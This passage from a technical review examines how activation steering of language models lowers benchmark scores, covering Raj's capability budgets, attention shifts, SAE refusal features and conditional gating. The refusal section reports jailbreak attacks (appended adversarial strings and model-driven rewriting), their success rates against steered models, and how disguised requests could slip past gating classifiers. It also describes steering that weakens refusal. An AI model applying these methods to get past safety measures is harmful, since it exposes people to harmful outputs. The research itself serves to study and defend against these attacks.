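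Raj uses separate data to build the vectors, choose the settings and test them. Raj chooses the layer first, looking only at behaviour. A scan of every layer at coefficients of +1 and −1 finds the layer where the two produce the biggest difference. Raj then tries nine coefficients, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, on that layer and its neighbours, nine layers in all. Raj adds each layer's best gain from positive steering to its best gain from negative steering and picks the layer with the highest total. The chosen layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, which all have 32 layers, and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28.

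Raj uses the benchmarks only after the layer is fixed. Raj then runs every coefficient on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag and keeps those whose lower confidence bound stays within the budget on all three. Among these, Raj picks the one that changes the behaviour most in the wanted direction. If none qualifies, Raj sets the coefficient to zero, which leaves the model unsteered.

Choosing the layer on behaviour alone is simple, but it probably overstates the benchmark loss that steering has to cause. A neighbouring layer might steer slightly less well with a much smaller loss, and this procedure would miss it. Raj notes that the method does not search for the best combination of layer and coefficient.

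Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases for each budget. Raj then tested every chosen setting on new data without changing it. A setting passed if its effect on behaviour was still clearly above zero and its losses on new questions from all three benchmarks were still within the budget.

| Budget | Cases with a non-zero coefficient | Survived both tests | Share of non-zero cases | Share of all 56 cases |
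|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point budget, the procedure left the model unsteered in 32 of 56 cases. Of the 24 settings it chose, 23 still changed the behaviour on new data, but only 9 stayed within the budget, perhaps partly because of the cautious confidence bounds. A developer who insisted on this limit would have had confirmed steering in about one case in six.

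With a 3-point budget, 15 of the 55 settings failed: eight only on the benchmarks, four only on behaviour and three on both. Raising the budget to 5 points let only three more settings pass, partly because a looser budget often left the chosen coefficient unchanged. Of the 135 non-zero settings the procedure chose across the three budgets, 109 were distinct and 26 repeated a coefficient that a tighter budget had already allowed.

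The effects on behaviour carried over to new data much better than the benchmark scores did. The 109 settings raised the probability of the desired answer by an average of 12.5 points on the data used for selection and 12.4 points on the test data.

The models differed, though each had few cases. At the 1-point budget, four of Mistral's five non-zero settings survived and none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, survival ranged from 8 of 14 settings for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5. But Qwen2.5's behaviour changed the least, by an average of 8.1 points across all budgets, compared with 8.8 for Llama 3.1, 16.3 for Mistral and 16.8 for Llama 2.

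The benchmark that came closest to the limit also varied by model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for the other three. Checking only MMLU would have allowed steering strengths that pushed some of those three models past the limit on HellaSwag.

### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

A loss budget limits losses only on the tests used to choose the settings. Raj ran the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on two tests that were not used in the selection.

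GSM8K losses tended to be larger at stronger settings. The rank correlation between relative strength and loss was 0.57, where 1 would mean that every stronger setting had a larger loss. The average loss was 10.24 points, more than three times the loss budget, although the test had few questions. That average includes settings that had already failed the checks on new data, so a developer who discarded them might see a smaller loss.

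The other test measured how well the models predict ordinary text, using passages from Wikipedia. Perplexity is the standard score for this. If p is the probability that the model gives to each actual next token, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

Steering raised perplexity (lower is better) by 6.63% on average, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 6%. This average uses 32,768 predictions per model, so it is much less noisy than the GSM8K result. The rank correlation between the perplexity increase and relative steering strength was 0.82.

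Perplexity therefore rises fairly predictably with strength, but at a different rate in each model. Raj also calculated the linear correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It was between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model but only 0.63 when all four were pooled. A developer could use a short sweep on one model to estimate its damage at other strengths, but would need a new sweep for each new model. It is unclear how much a 6% rise in perplexity would matter to a user.

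Steering also left some free-form replies unfinished, a failure that a multiple-choice test cannot detect. The unfinished replies that Raj left out of the behaviour test all came from Llama 3.1 8B at its 3-point settings. Steering the model away from refusal produced 7 of them in 24 prompts, and steering it towards hallucination produced 5 in 24.

None of these results show whether the loss comes from the concept in the vector or from the size of the push. Raj did compare the real vectors with three sets of controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. The real vectors changed the target behaviour by 12.4 points on average, and all the controls had average effects close to zero.

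That is good evidence that the effect on behaviour depends on the direction. But Raj did not run MMLU, GSM8K or any other capability benchmark with the control vectors. A random vector of the same length might have lowered the scores just as much, in which case much of the loss would come from adding any vector of that length, regardless of its direction.

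## What inside the model causes the loss

Researchers have traced parts of the path from a steering vector added at one layer to a wrong answer many layers later, sometimes after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The best-supported explanation is that steering draws the model's attention away from the words it needs to answer the question. But the direct evidence comes from steering the attention mechanism itself, while most of the studies in earlier sections steered the residual stream. It is less clear how much of the loss comes from the size of the steering vector alone.

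### What the next layer receives

A steering vector at right angles to the activation turns it by an angle whose tangent is η. The cosine of that angle, which is 1 for no turn and 0 for a right angle, follows from η:

cosine = 1 / √(1 + η²)

which is about 0.98 at η = 0.2, 0.89 at 0.5 and 0.71 at 1.

These numbers matter because of the rescaling that Vu and Nguyen point to. The model rescales the input to each layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and to its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Because of this rescaling, adding a steering vector shrinks everything else in the activation. At η = 1, the next layer receives the original content at 71% of its normal size, next to a steering component just as large. At η = 0.2, it receives the original content at 98%. For small pushes, doubling η roughly quadruples the shrinkage, which fits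 the flat range around zero in most sweeps. This fit does not prove that shrinkage causes the loss, since later layers also react to the steering component itself.

### Length and angle

Each layer rescales its input, so the length of the steered activation has no effect on the rescaled input. Length still matters because each layer adds its output to the residual stream without rescaling it, and the same output changes the direction of a long stream less than that of a short one.

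*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering every token at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model. Steering strength is γ, the cosine between the steered activation and the steering direction. For an activation that starts perpendicular to that direction, the tested γ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to η of about 0.10, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.98.

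Rotation and addition can both bring an activation to the same γ. For an activation of length 10 and a target γ of 0.7, rotation keeps the length at 10, leaving about 7 units of the original content and 7 units along the steering direction. Addition keeps all 10 units of the original content and adds 9.8 along the steering direction, making the activation 14 units long. Both results point in the same direction, so the next layer receives the same input from each. Yet at high γ, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and often lowered MMLU accuracy further.

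To test the effect of length alone, the researchers rotated the activation to a fixed γ and then multiplied its length by a factor β. The table gives the average perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

| γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

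The activation's length hardly matters at low γ. At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cuts the perplexity multiple from 152 to 84, but the model still can't write normal text. The angle matters far more, since raising γ from 0.3 to 0.7 at constant length multiplies perplexity by almost 90. The strongest setting was also worse at steering. With β = 1, the target behaviour increased by an average of 6.7 points at γ = 0.5 but only 3.5 at 0.7.

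The researchers suggest that an activation of fixed length has limited room, so a strong concept leaves less space for other information. This doesn't quite fit their test, because β lengthens the concept and everything else equally, so the concept's share stays the same. It seems more likely that a longer activation dilutes whatever the later layers add in response to an unusual input. The experiments don't test either explanation.

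Another comparison in the same study suggests that changes in activation length may not fully explain the loss. Ordinary CAA and a version that restores the original length had almost the same perplexity, but a method that rotated every token's activation by the same angle, also preserving length, did much worse at high strength. How the rotation is distributed across tokens therefore seems to matter. One possible reason is the first token of the prompt, which has an unusually long activation in Llama and Qwen models and receives spare attention from many attention heads. Adding a fixed vector barely rotates such a long activation, while the constant-angle method rotates it as much as any other.

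Raj's controls left open whether any push of the same size would do the same damage, and a further experiment helps answer this. The researchers kept γ and the length constant and turned the rest of the activation by another 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22 to 23% and MMLU accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Turning towards random directions raised perplexity by 15 to 21%, while turning towards the directions along which activations normally vary most raised it by 32 to 43%. A push of a given size therefore seems to do more harm along directions the model uses heavily. The evidence is thin because there were only two test cases for each of these two kinds of direction, and the whole study used one layer per model and one random seed.

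### Attention moves to the wrong tokens

When a model works out the price of a pizza order, its attention heads have to retrieve the price given in the question. At the current token, a head computes a vector called a query, and every token up to and including the current one has a vector called a key. The score for token j is the inner product of the query q and the key k_j, divided by √d, a constant that depends on the size of the head. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting more weight.

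Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector r, multiplied by a strength λ, to the query. The new score is

score_j = q·k_j / √d + λ r·k_j / √d

Softmax ignores any amount added equally to every score, so steering changes attention only if the second term differs between tokens. If the price has a score of 3 and a filler word has a score of 1, the price gets 88% of the attention. If steering lowers the price's score by 1 and raises the filler word's score by 1, each gets 50%.

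Luo and colleagues looked for this shift in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each head, they defined the focus tokens as the smallest set that received 80% of the head's attention without steering. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. They then steered the model towards power-seeking at λ = 4 while it processed ordinary tasks, including arithmetic, and counted each head at each generated token as one case. The share of attention on the focus tokens fell by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases and by at least 25 points in 10%. On prompts about power, the figures were similar (29% and 8%), so the shift does not depend on the model talking about the steered topic.

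Some of the wrong answers show this effect. One GSM8K question gives the cost of a pizza delivery as $15 and asks for the total with a tip. The steered model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. On 100 GSM8K questions at λ = 5, accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, and 11% of replies wrongly claimed that information was missing. These replies explain at most half of the 22-point loss. Lost attention could also cause errors that are harder to spot, such as using the wrong number, but the study did not count these.

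Luo and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing the suspected cause. They ranked heads by how strongly the steering vector would shift scores between focus tokens and the rest. In the top 20% of heads, they removed the parts of the vector most responsible for these shifts, and they steered the other heads as before. On the same 100 questions, accuracy rose to 70% and false claims of missing information fell to 1%. The power-seeking score fell only slightly, from 2.50 to 2.43, compared with 1.15 for the unsteered model.

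A second experiment, which steered towards truthful answers at λ = 4, tested whether the remedy worked only by weakening the steering. The last column shows the average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K. In the main experiment, the unsteered model scored 70.5% on HellaSwag and 75.2% on GSM8K.

| Steering applied | TruthfulQA score | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
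| Riskiest 20% of heads only | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Other 80% of heads only | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All heads, with a shorter vector in the riskiest 20% | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| All heads, with the harmful parts removed in the riskiest 20% | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The last two rows use vectors of equal length in the risky heads and have nearly equal effects on truthfulness, but their benchmark scores differ by 26 points. So at least for query steering, much of the loss depends on the vector's direction, not just its length. The second and third rows show that steering a fifth of the heads did more damage than steering the other four-fifths.

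This kind of steering seems to require some shift in attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the steering vector that caused any large change in attention, whether to focus tokens or to others, benchmark scores recovered but most of the steering effect disappeared.

If the attention account is right, losses should also be larger in longer texts, where more irrelevant tokens compete with the few that matter. Luo and colleagues steered a model to put its replies in quotation marks and asked it to find a value hidden in filler text. Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy fell from 100% to 97.8% without steering and from 99.5% to 72.6% with query steering. This pattern fits the account, though the test covers only one model and one simple behaviour.

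Query steering is easier to analyze because it affects attention only through the query. An edit to the residual stream also changes the keys, the values that heads copy, and the input to the MLP. Luo and colleagues prove that if the same vector is added to every token's rescaled input, the change in the keys shifts all the scores for a given query equally, so only the change in the query affects attention at that layer. The proof does not cover the usual form of CAA, which steers every token after the question but not the question itself. Only the steered tokens' keys then shift, which could change how much the model attends to its own reply compared with the question.

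Residual-stream steering changes attention in at least one setting. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds the directions of SAE features to the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B to make the model answer from a supplied passage even when the passage contradicts what it learned in training. In the paper's examples, features that made the model follow the passage raised the attention scores on the answer in the passage, in most heads of an important later layer. One such feature lowered many of these scores in the layer directly above and raised them only further up, so checking the next layer alone could mislead. The study did not measure attention on the benchmarks where steering caused losses, so it does not show that steering changes attention in the same way there.

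### Steering one token or every token

The number of steered tokens can decide whether a model loses almost nothing or fails completely. Zhang and colleagues normally steered only the last token of the prompt. To check for side effects, they ran MMLU both that way and with every token steered. They compared SPARE, an earlier method that changes many SAE features over four to six layers, with their own method, Key Path Identification (KPI), which picks 8 to 15 features in total. The table gives MMLU accuracy, in per cent, with features chosen on one of their two datasets.

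| Model | Unsteered | SPARE, last token | SPARE, all tokens | KPI, last token | KPI, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.1 | 64.1 | 24.2 | 64.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 | 64.3 | 26.3 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.6 | 68.9 | 23.0 | 69.6 | 60.1 |

Neither method lowered accuracy by as much as a point when it steered only the last token. When SPARE steered every token, accuracy fell to roughly the 25% expected from guessing in all three models, and they produced fragments of web addresses. Gemma 2 9B scored 22.95% on both datasets with SPARE, which suggests it may have given the same letter for every question.

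Steering only the last token does less harm than steering every token, even though the model produces its answer letter at the last token. The main reason is probably that steering every token distorts the earlier ones. When only the last token is steered, the model has already processed the question undisturbed, and attention heads above the steered layers can still bring in intact information from earlier tokens. The study did not test this explanation directly. Steering every token also edits many tokens that have nothing to do with the target behaviour, a problem that recurs with honesty steering.

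Coverage may matter less than the collapse suggests, because Zhang and colleagues reused settings that worked for a single token. A lower strength might have preserved much of the accuracy even with every token steered. KPI also lost far less than SPARE under the same coverage, but the methods differ in features, layers and strengths, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. Sauter and Schirmer also steered every token, yet their MMLU losses stayed small. Wide coverage seems to multiply the damage from strong or badly aimed steering and to matter much less when the steering is mild.

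Steering a single token can still make a long answer wrong. On GSM8K, SPARE applied to the last prompt token lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 points, depending on the model and dataset, and KPI lowered it by 1.1 to 5.2. The edited activation stays in the model's memory of the prompt, so every token of the solution can attend to it. The edit also influences the first word of the solution, which affects the rest.

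The number of tokens steered may also help explain why Yu and colleagues, who steered only the last prompt token, found smaller MMLU losses than Anthropic, which steered during both the question and the answer. The two studies also differ in model, steering vector and steering strength.

### Predicting the damage before steering

If a vector does harm by overlapping with directions the model needs, some of that harm should be predictable from the vector alone. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this on 300 SAE features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of many short texts and measured stability, meaning whether the feature changed the model's next-token predictions in a similar way across texts. Duan also measured collateral spread, the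 number of other SAE features at a later layer whose activations changed noticeably.

A simple calculation explains why the spread should be predictable. For a small push, the change in another feature is roughly

change ≈ α × (sensitivity of that feature · steering direction)

A steering direction that overlaps with the sensitivities of many features should therefore disturb many of them. Measuring every overlap would have taken a lot of compute, so Duan used substitutes that need no steering. These included how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its neighbours, how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its direction would affect the model's output if nothing else in the model responded. Duan combined them in a regression and tested it on features that were not used to fit it.

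The rank correlation between predicted and actual collateral spread was 0.56 for GPT-2 small, 0.61 for Pythia, 0.38 for Gemma and 0.63 for Llama. For stability, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. Predictions based only on how often a feature fires were clearly worse in all four models. The correlations may partly reflect steering strength, because Duan did not rescale the directions to a common length, and in Llama a direction's length was closely related to the size of its effect.

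A separate test on new texts controlled for this by comparing features with similar predicted effect sizes. In Llama, the 25 features that the regression ranked as cleanest moved about a quarter fewer other features per unit of effect than the 25 it ranked as messiest, but were no more stable. In Pythia, the clean group was more stable but did not differ significantly in spread. In Gemma, it had slightly less spread. It was better on both measures only in GPT-2 small. The most useful single predictor also differed between models, so a developer would have to steer a sample of features in each new model and refit the regression.

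These results do not predict benchmark losses. Moving many other features might harm arithmetic badly or hardly at all, depending on the features, and Duan did not compare the predictions with MMLU or GSM8K scores. The calculation behind the predictors also assumes weak steering, but the largest benchmark losses come from strong steering. In GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral spread held at coefficients of 0.5 and 1 but weakened at 2.

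Luo and colleagues' head ranking comes closer to predicting benchmark loss. They calculated it from the steering vector and from keys recorded while the unsteered model read 4,000 ordinary prompts, which took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Steering the heads it marked as risky caused larger losses on HellaSwag and GSM8K. The ranking shows where in the model the damage is likely to arise, but not how many points the model will lose at a given steering strength.

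## Refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, usually because answering could cause harm. Disguised requests often get past this training, so several research groups have tried steering models towards refusal as an extra safeguard. The steered models' benchmark results range from no measurable loss to the loss of almost the entire score, sometimes within a single paper.

### Steering Phi-3 Mini in 2024

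In a detailed early study published in November 2024, O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs at six depths of Phi-3 Mini and kept the one after layer 6 because it reconstructed the activations far more accurately than the others.

To find a refusal feature, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Of these, 52 were active on at least two tokens. They then steered with each one in turn on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests that includes many disguised as role-play. Only five features raised the share of unsafe prompts refused by more than 10 points, so a feature that is active during a refusal doesn't necessarily cause it. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, followed by feature 20528. The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the final evaluation, which may slightly inflate the measured refusal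 gains.

The table gives results for both features, in per cent. The refusal columns are for Wild Guard.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Feature 20528 clamped at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| Feature 22373 clamped at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
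| Both clamped at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |

With feature 22373 clamped at 12, the model refused nearly every unsafe prompt but also two-thirds of the safe ones. On XSTest, whose safe prompts look dangerous (one asks how to kill a Python process), refusals of safe prompts rose from 21.6% to 45.6%. Clamping both features at 12 reduced MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 74 points, compared with a 47-point loss in the main experiment.

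Raising the clamp on feature 22373 from 10, the paper's balanced setting, to 12 increased correct refusals by about 5 points but lowered scores by another 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K.

Comparing the features at the same clamp is therefore misleading. Feature 20528 appears to do far less damage when both are clamped at 12. But feature 22373 at 10 gained more refusals than feature 20528 at 12, with a slightly smaller MMLU loss, though feature 20528 preserved more of the model's arithmetic. The comparison at 12 is still useful because the SAE's feature directions all have length one, so clamping either feature at 12 adds a vector of nearly the same length. The 21-point gap between their MMLU scores must come mostly from the vectors' directions.

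The clamp value needed also depends on the attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested an automated attack that appends a computer-generated string to a harmful request. Clamping both features at low values stopped most of these attacks.

| Clamp on both features | Successful attacks | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 84.5 |
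| 5 | 8.0 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 83.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 81.7 |

The researchers generated the strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who targeted the steered one might do better. An attack that uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request was much harder to stop. When the researchers steered with feature 22373 alone, this attack's average success rate fell from 91% to 87% at a clamp of 4, 41% at 10 and 10% at 12. At 12, the model had lost nearly half its MMLU score.

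As an alternative to steering, adding a safety system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts to 69.5%, and O'Brien and colleagues report that it had little effect on benchmark scores.

### Refused questions and wrong answers

Over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, is an obvious suspect for the lost marks, because a refused exam question scores zero. If a steered model refuses a share r of the questions and answers the rest as well as before, then

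steered score = (1 − r) × unsteered score

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered Phi-3 Mini's benchmark answers. The model gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it chose C far more often than any other letter. Over-refusal alone could have explained the results at a clamp of 12 only if the model had refused 48% of the MMLU questions and 57% of the GSM8K problems.

Large losses also occurred in MMLU subjects that rarely involve grim events. The three largest, 51 to 54 points, were in high-school history courses, which do cover such events, but marketing had the next largest loss at 48 points, and high-school computer science lost 41.

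O'Brien and colleagues also steered with a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. The benchmark losses were sometimes larger than those from the refusal feature, so this kind of steering can lower scores without pushing the model towards refusal. In one reply, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

The refusal feature may also affect more than refusal. In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the feature's natural strength instead of fixing it at a constant. Multiplying by 100 lowered MMLU by only about a point, but multiplying by 500 lowered it to 1.8%. Multiplication has no effect on an inactive feature, so this one must already be active on ordinary exam questions.

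The model refused no questions on these benchmarks, but it refused 68% of safe Wild Guard prompts. The benchmark prompts probably discouraged refusals because they included worked examples showing the expected form of answer (five for MMLU, eight for GSM8K and ten for TruthfulQA). Benchmark loss can therefore miss one of the main side effects of refusal steering, and developers have to measure over-refusal separately.

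### The share due to the SAE

O'Brien and colleagues also ran Phi-3 Mini with the SAE inserted and no feature clamped. It scored 66.46% on MMLU, 66.25% on TruthfulQA and 85.67% on GSM8K. That is 2.3 points below the original model on MMLU, but 1.3 points above it on TruthfulQA and 3.2 points above it on GSM8K.

Inserting the SAE can explain at most 2.3 of the 32.8 MMLU points lost at a clamp of 12, so the clamp itself accounts for at least 30.5. At a clamp of 10, the clamp accounts for at least 7.8 of the 10.2 points lost. The SAE's share is probably less than 2.3 points, because the unclamped run seems to have left out the SAE's reconstruction error, which the steered runs add back.

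The distinction between loss from the SAE itself and loss from clamping matters more at low strengths. With both features clamped at 4, MMLU fell by 3.0 points, not much more than the 2.3 points it fell with the SAE alone.

### Two features in Llama 3.1 8B

To check whether the result was specific to Phi-3 Mini, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again after layer 6, and tested two refusal features at a range of clamp values. The table shows selected results in per cent, with refusals measured on Wild Guard.

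| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| Feature 28305 at 1.5 | 72.8 | 6.9 | 65.6 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Feature 28305 at 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5 | 7.9 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 38.9 |
| Feature 28305 at 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
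| Feature 28305 at 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.1 |
| Feature 22992 at 4.0 | 88.3 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Feature 28305 at 2.0 and feature 22992 at 2.5 produced the same share of correct refusals and almost the same over-refusal. Their MMLU scores differ by 1.4 points, but their GSM8K scores differ by 38 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen little reason to prefer either one.

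Steering strength matters just as much. Clamping feature 28305 at 1.5 raised correct refusals by 13 points, lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.4 points and did not lower GSM8K accuracy. Clamping it at 3.0 raised correct refusals by 22 points but eliminated almost all of the model's arithmetic ability. Most of that loss occurred between 2.5 and 3.0, so a sweep with wide steps could easily miss where it begins.

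At the highest clamps, the model stopped giving usable answers. With feature 22992 at 6, it scored 3.7% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so most of its replies can't have contained a valid letter. At that setting, the judging model counted 91% of replies to unsafe prompts as refusals, but some of these may have been broken text.

The paper's main text reports that Llama refused 60.65% of safe XSTest prompts with feature 28305 at 2.5, but its appendix reports 8.00%. The higher figure is identical to the GSM8K score in the same row, so it is probably a copying error. If so, steering left Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest unchanged while its GSM8K score fell by 18 points, which is further evidence that Llama did not lose those points by refusing to answer.

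Milder refusal steering with other methods has caused smaller losses, as in Panickssery and colleagues' two-option test and Raj's capability-budget study. Layer choice may also contribute to the difference. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 for the accuracy of its SAE, and a later layer, like those the CAA studies used, might have produced the same refusals with smaller losses.

### Rotating activations around a full circle

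Vu and Nguyen reported a very different result in October 2025. Their method, Angular Steering, rotates activations within a plane just before every attention and MLP block, so it edits the model in many more places than a single SAE does. They tested 36 angles, spaced 10 degrees apart, on six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The models were tested at each steering angle on tinyBenchmarks, which contains 100-question versions of MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and the common-sense test WinoGrande. In five of the models, scores stayed close to the unsteered baseline at every angle, and some rose above it.

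The exception was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose scores fell on all the benchmarks at rotations between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen suggest that small models pack more features into the same plane, so the rotation also disturbs features other than refusal. Part of the GSM8K loss came from formatting. The model often reached the right answer but did not write it in the form the strict scoring rule required, and a lenient rule that took the last number in the reply gave higher scores.

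Studies that steer models to refuse less mostly report benchmark scores close to those of the unsteered models, with larger losses in some small models and at poorly chosen settings.

These small losses are less reassuring than they look, partly because the tests are short. A score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the sweep could detect a collapse but could not reliably detect a loss of 2 or 3 points. Vu and Nguyen also published the scores as plots, without giving a number for each angle.

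The sweep also used a selective version of the method, which rotates an activation only if it already points partly towards refusal. Vu and Nguyen show that, in the layers where refusal is strong, activations from harmless prompts tend to point the other way, so the method probably left many activations on exam questions unchanged. When they rotated every activation instead, the models with 7 billion parameters or more still wrote coherent text, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often did not. Vu and Nguyen did not run the benchmark sweep on this non-selective version.

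Benchmark losses also depend on the steering plane. Vu and Nguyen use one fixed plane for every token. They compared it with a plane defined separately for each token by its activation and the refusal direction, which matches how vector addition and directional ablation work. With the per-token plane, benchmark scores fell sharply at most angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the highest perplexity at any angle was 35.1, compared with 2.3 with the fixed plane and 2.2 without steering.

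Simple geometry explains much of the difference. Rotating a vector of length p through an angle φ moves its tip by

displacement = 2p · sin(φ/2)

which is at most 2p. Suppose that only a fifth of an activation's length lies in the fixed plane. Even a half-turn then moves the activation by at most 0.4 of its length, which corresponds to a relative strength of 0.4. If the plane contains the whole activation, a half-turn moves it by twice its length and reverses it completely. The same angle can therefore be a mild edit in one plane and a destructive one in the other.

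### Steering only on flagged prompts

Arithmetic problems don't call for refusal, so a developer can steer only when a prompt looks dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on Phi-3 Mini with feature 22373 clamped at 12. A separate classifier labelled each prompt safe or unsafe, and prompts labelled safe skipped the SAE.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
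|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Always steered | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Steered only if flagged | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 84.7 |

Conditional steering kept nearly three-quarters of the gain in refusals and removed almost all of the benchmark loss. The remaining loss of 2.6 points on MMLU is weak evidence of damage, as is any change of 2 or 3 points in this study. Scores seem to vary by a couple of points between runs, since GSM8K rose by 2.2 points even though the classifier is unlikely to have flagged many grade-school arithmetic problems. All three conditional scores are also within a point of those from the run with an unclamped SAE, which might mean that the unsteered baseline came from a slightly different test set-up.

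The newer *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding on different models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B-Base and its 2-billion-parameter version. For each harmful prompt, the method switches off SAE features that support the harmful answer the unsteered model had begun to write. It also adds a few features linked to refusal during the first eight tokens of the reply. On a set of harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, it cut the larger model's harmful answers from 90.3% to 26.3% and raised its clear refusals from 3.7% to 63.7%.

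With this steering always on, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, and from 40.0% to 35.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A gate that steered only on prompts resembling known harmful ones brought the scores back to 49.9% and 40.0%, while harmful answers rose by only 0.4 points.

The losses are small, and Ding and colleagues measured them on only 100 questions, 70 from MMLU-Pro and 30 from GPQA. A loss of about 5 points is roughly three questions on MMLU-Pro and one or two on GPQA. They reran the same 100 questions with each harmful prompt's version of the steering, which averages over differences in the steering but not over the choice of questions.

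The count of changed answers is more informative than the net loss. Always-on steering changed 26.4% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, but the net loss was much smaller because some changes turned wrong answers into right ones or into other wrong ones. With the gate, only 0.1% of answers changed. Steering changed 41.3% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers, yet the model lost nothing on MMLU-Pro and 0.2 points on GPQA. Its unsteered GPQA score was 26.7%, close to the 25% chance level, so a loss there would be hard to detect.

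Ding and colleagues also tested a method that they credit to O'Brien and colleagues, and the model lost only 2 points on MMLU-Pro and none on GPQA. But their version suppresses features linked to harmful prompts instead of amplifying refusal features, so the result neither confirms nor overturns the 2024 figures. The method was also a poor safeguard, since the model still gave harmful answers to 65% of the disguised requests.

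Both studies probably tested their gates under favourable conditions. O'Brien and colleagues used the Wild Guard team's classifier and tested it on Wild Guard prompts. Ding and colleagues calibrated their gate on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, and it opened on 99.3% of harmful test prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones. An attacker who disguised a request well enough to fool the gate would reach the unsteered model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that such classifiers are known to be vulnerable to these attacks.

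## Truthfulness and honesty

A truthful answer contains no falsehood, while an honest one matches what the speaker believes, so a model can be honest and still wrong. Researchers have steered models towards both, with effects on MMLU ranging from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 16. The best evidence on what determines the size of the loss comes from a 2026 study that steered the same model along the same direction with three rules for how far to push each token's activations.

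### Inference-time intervention

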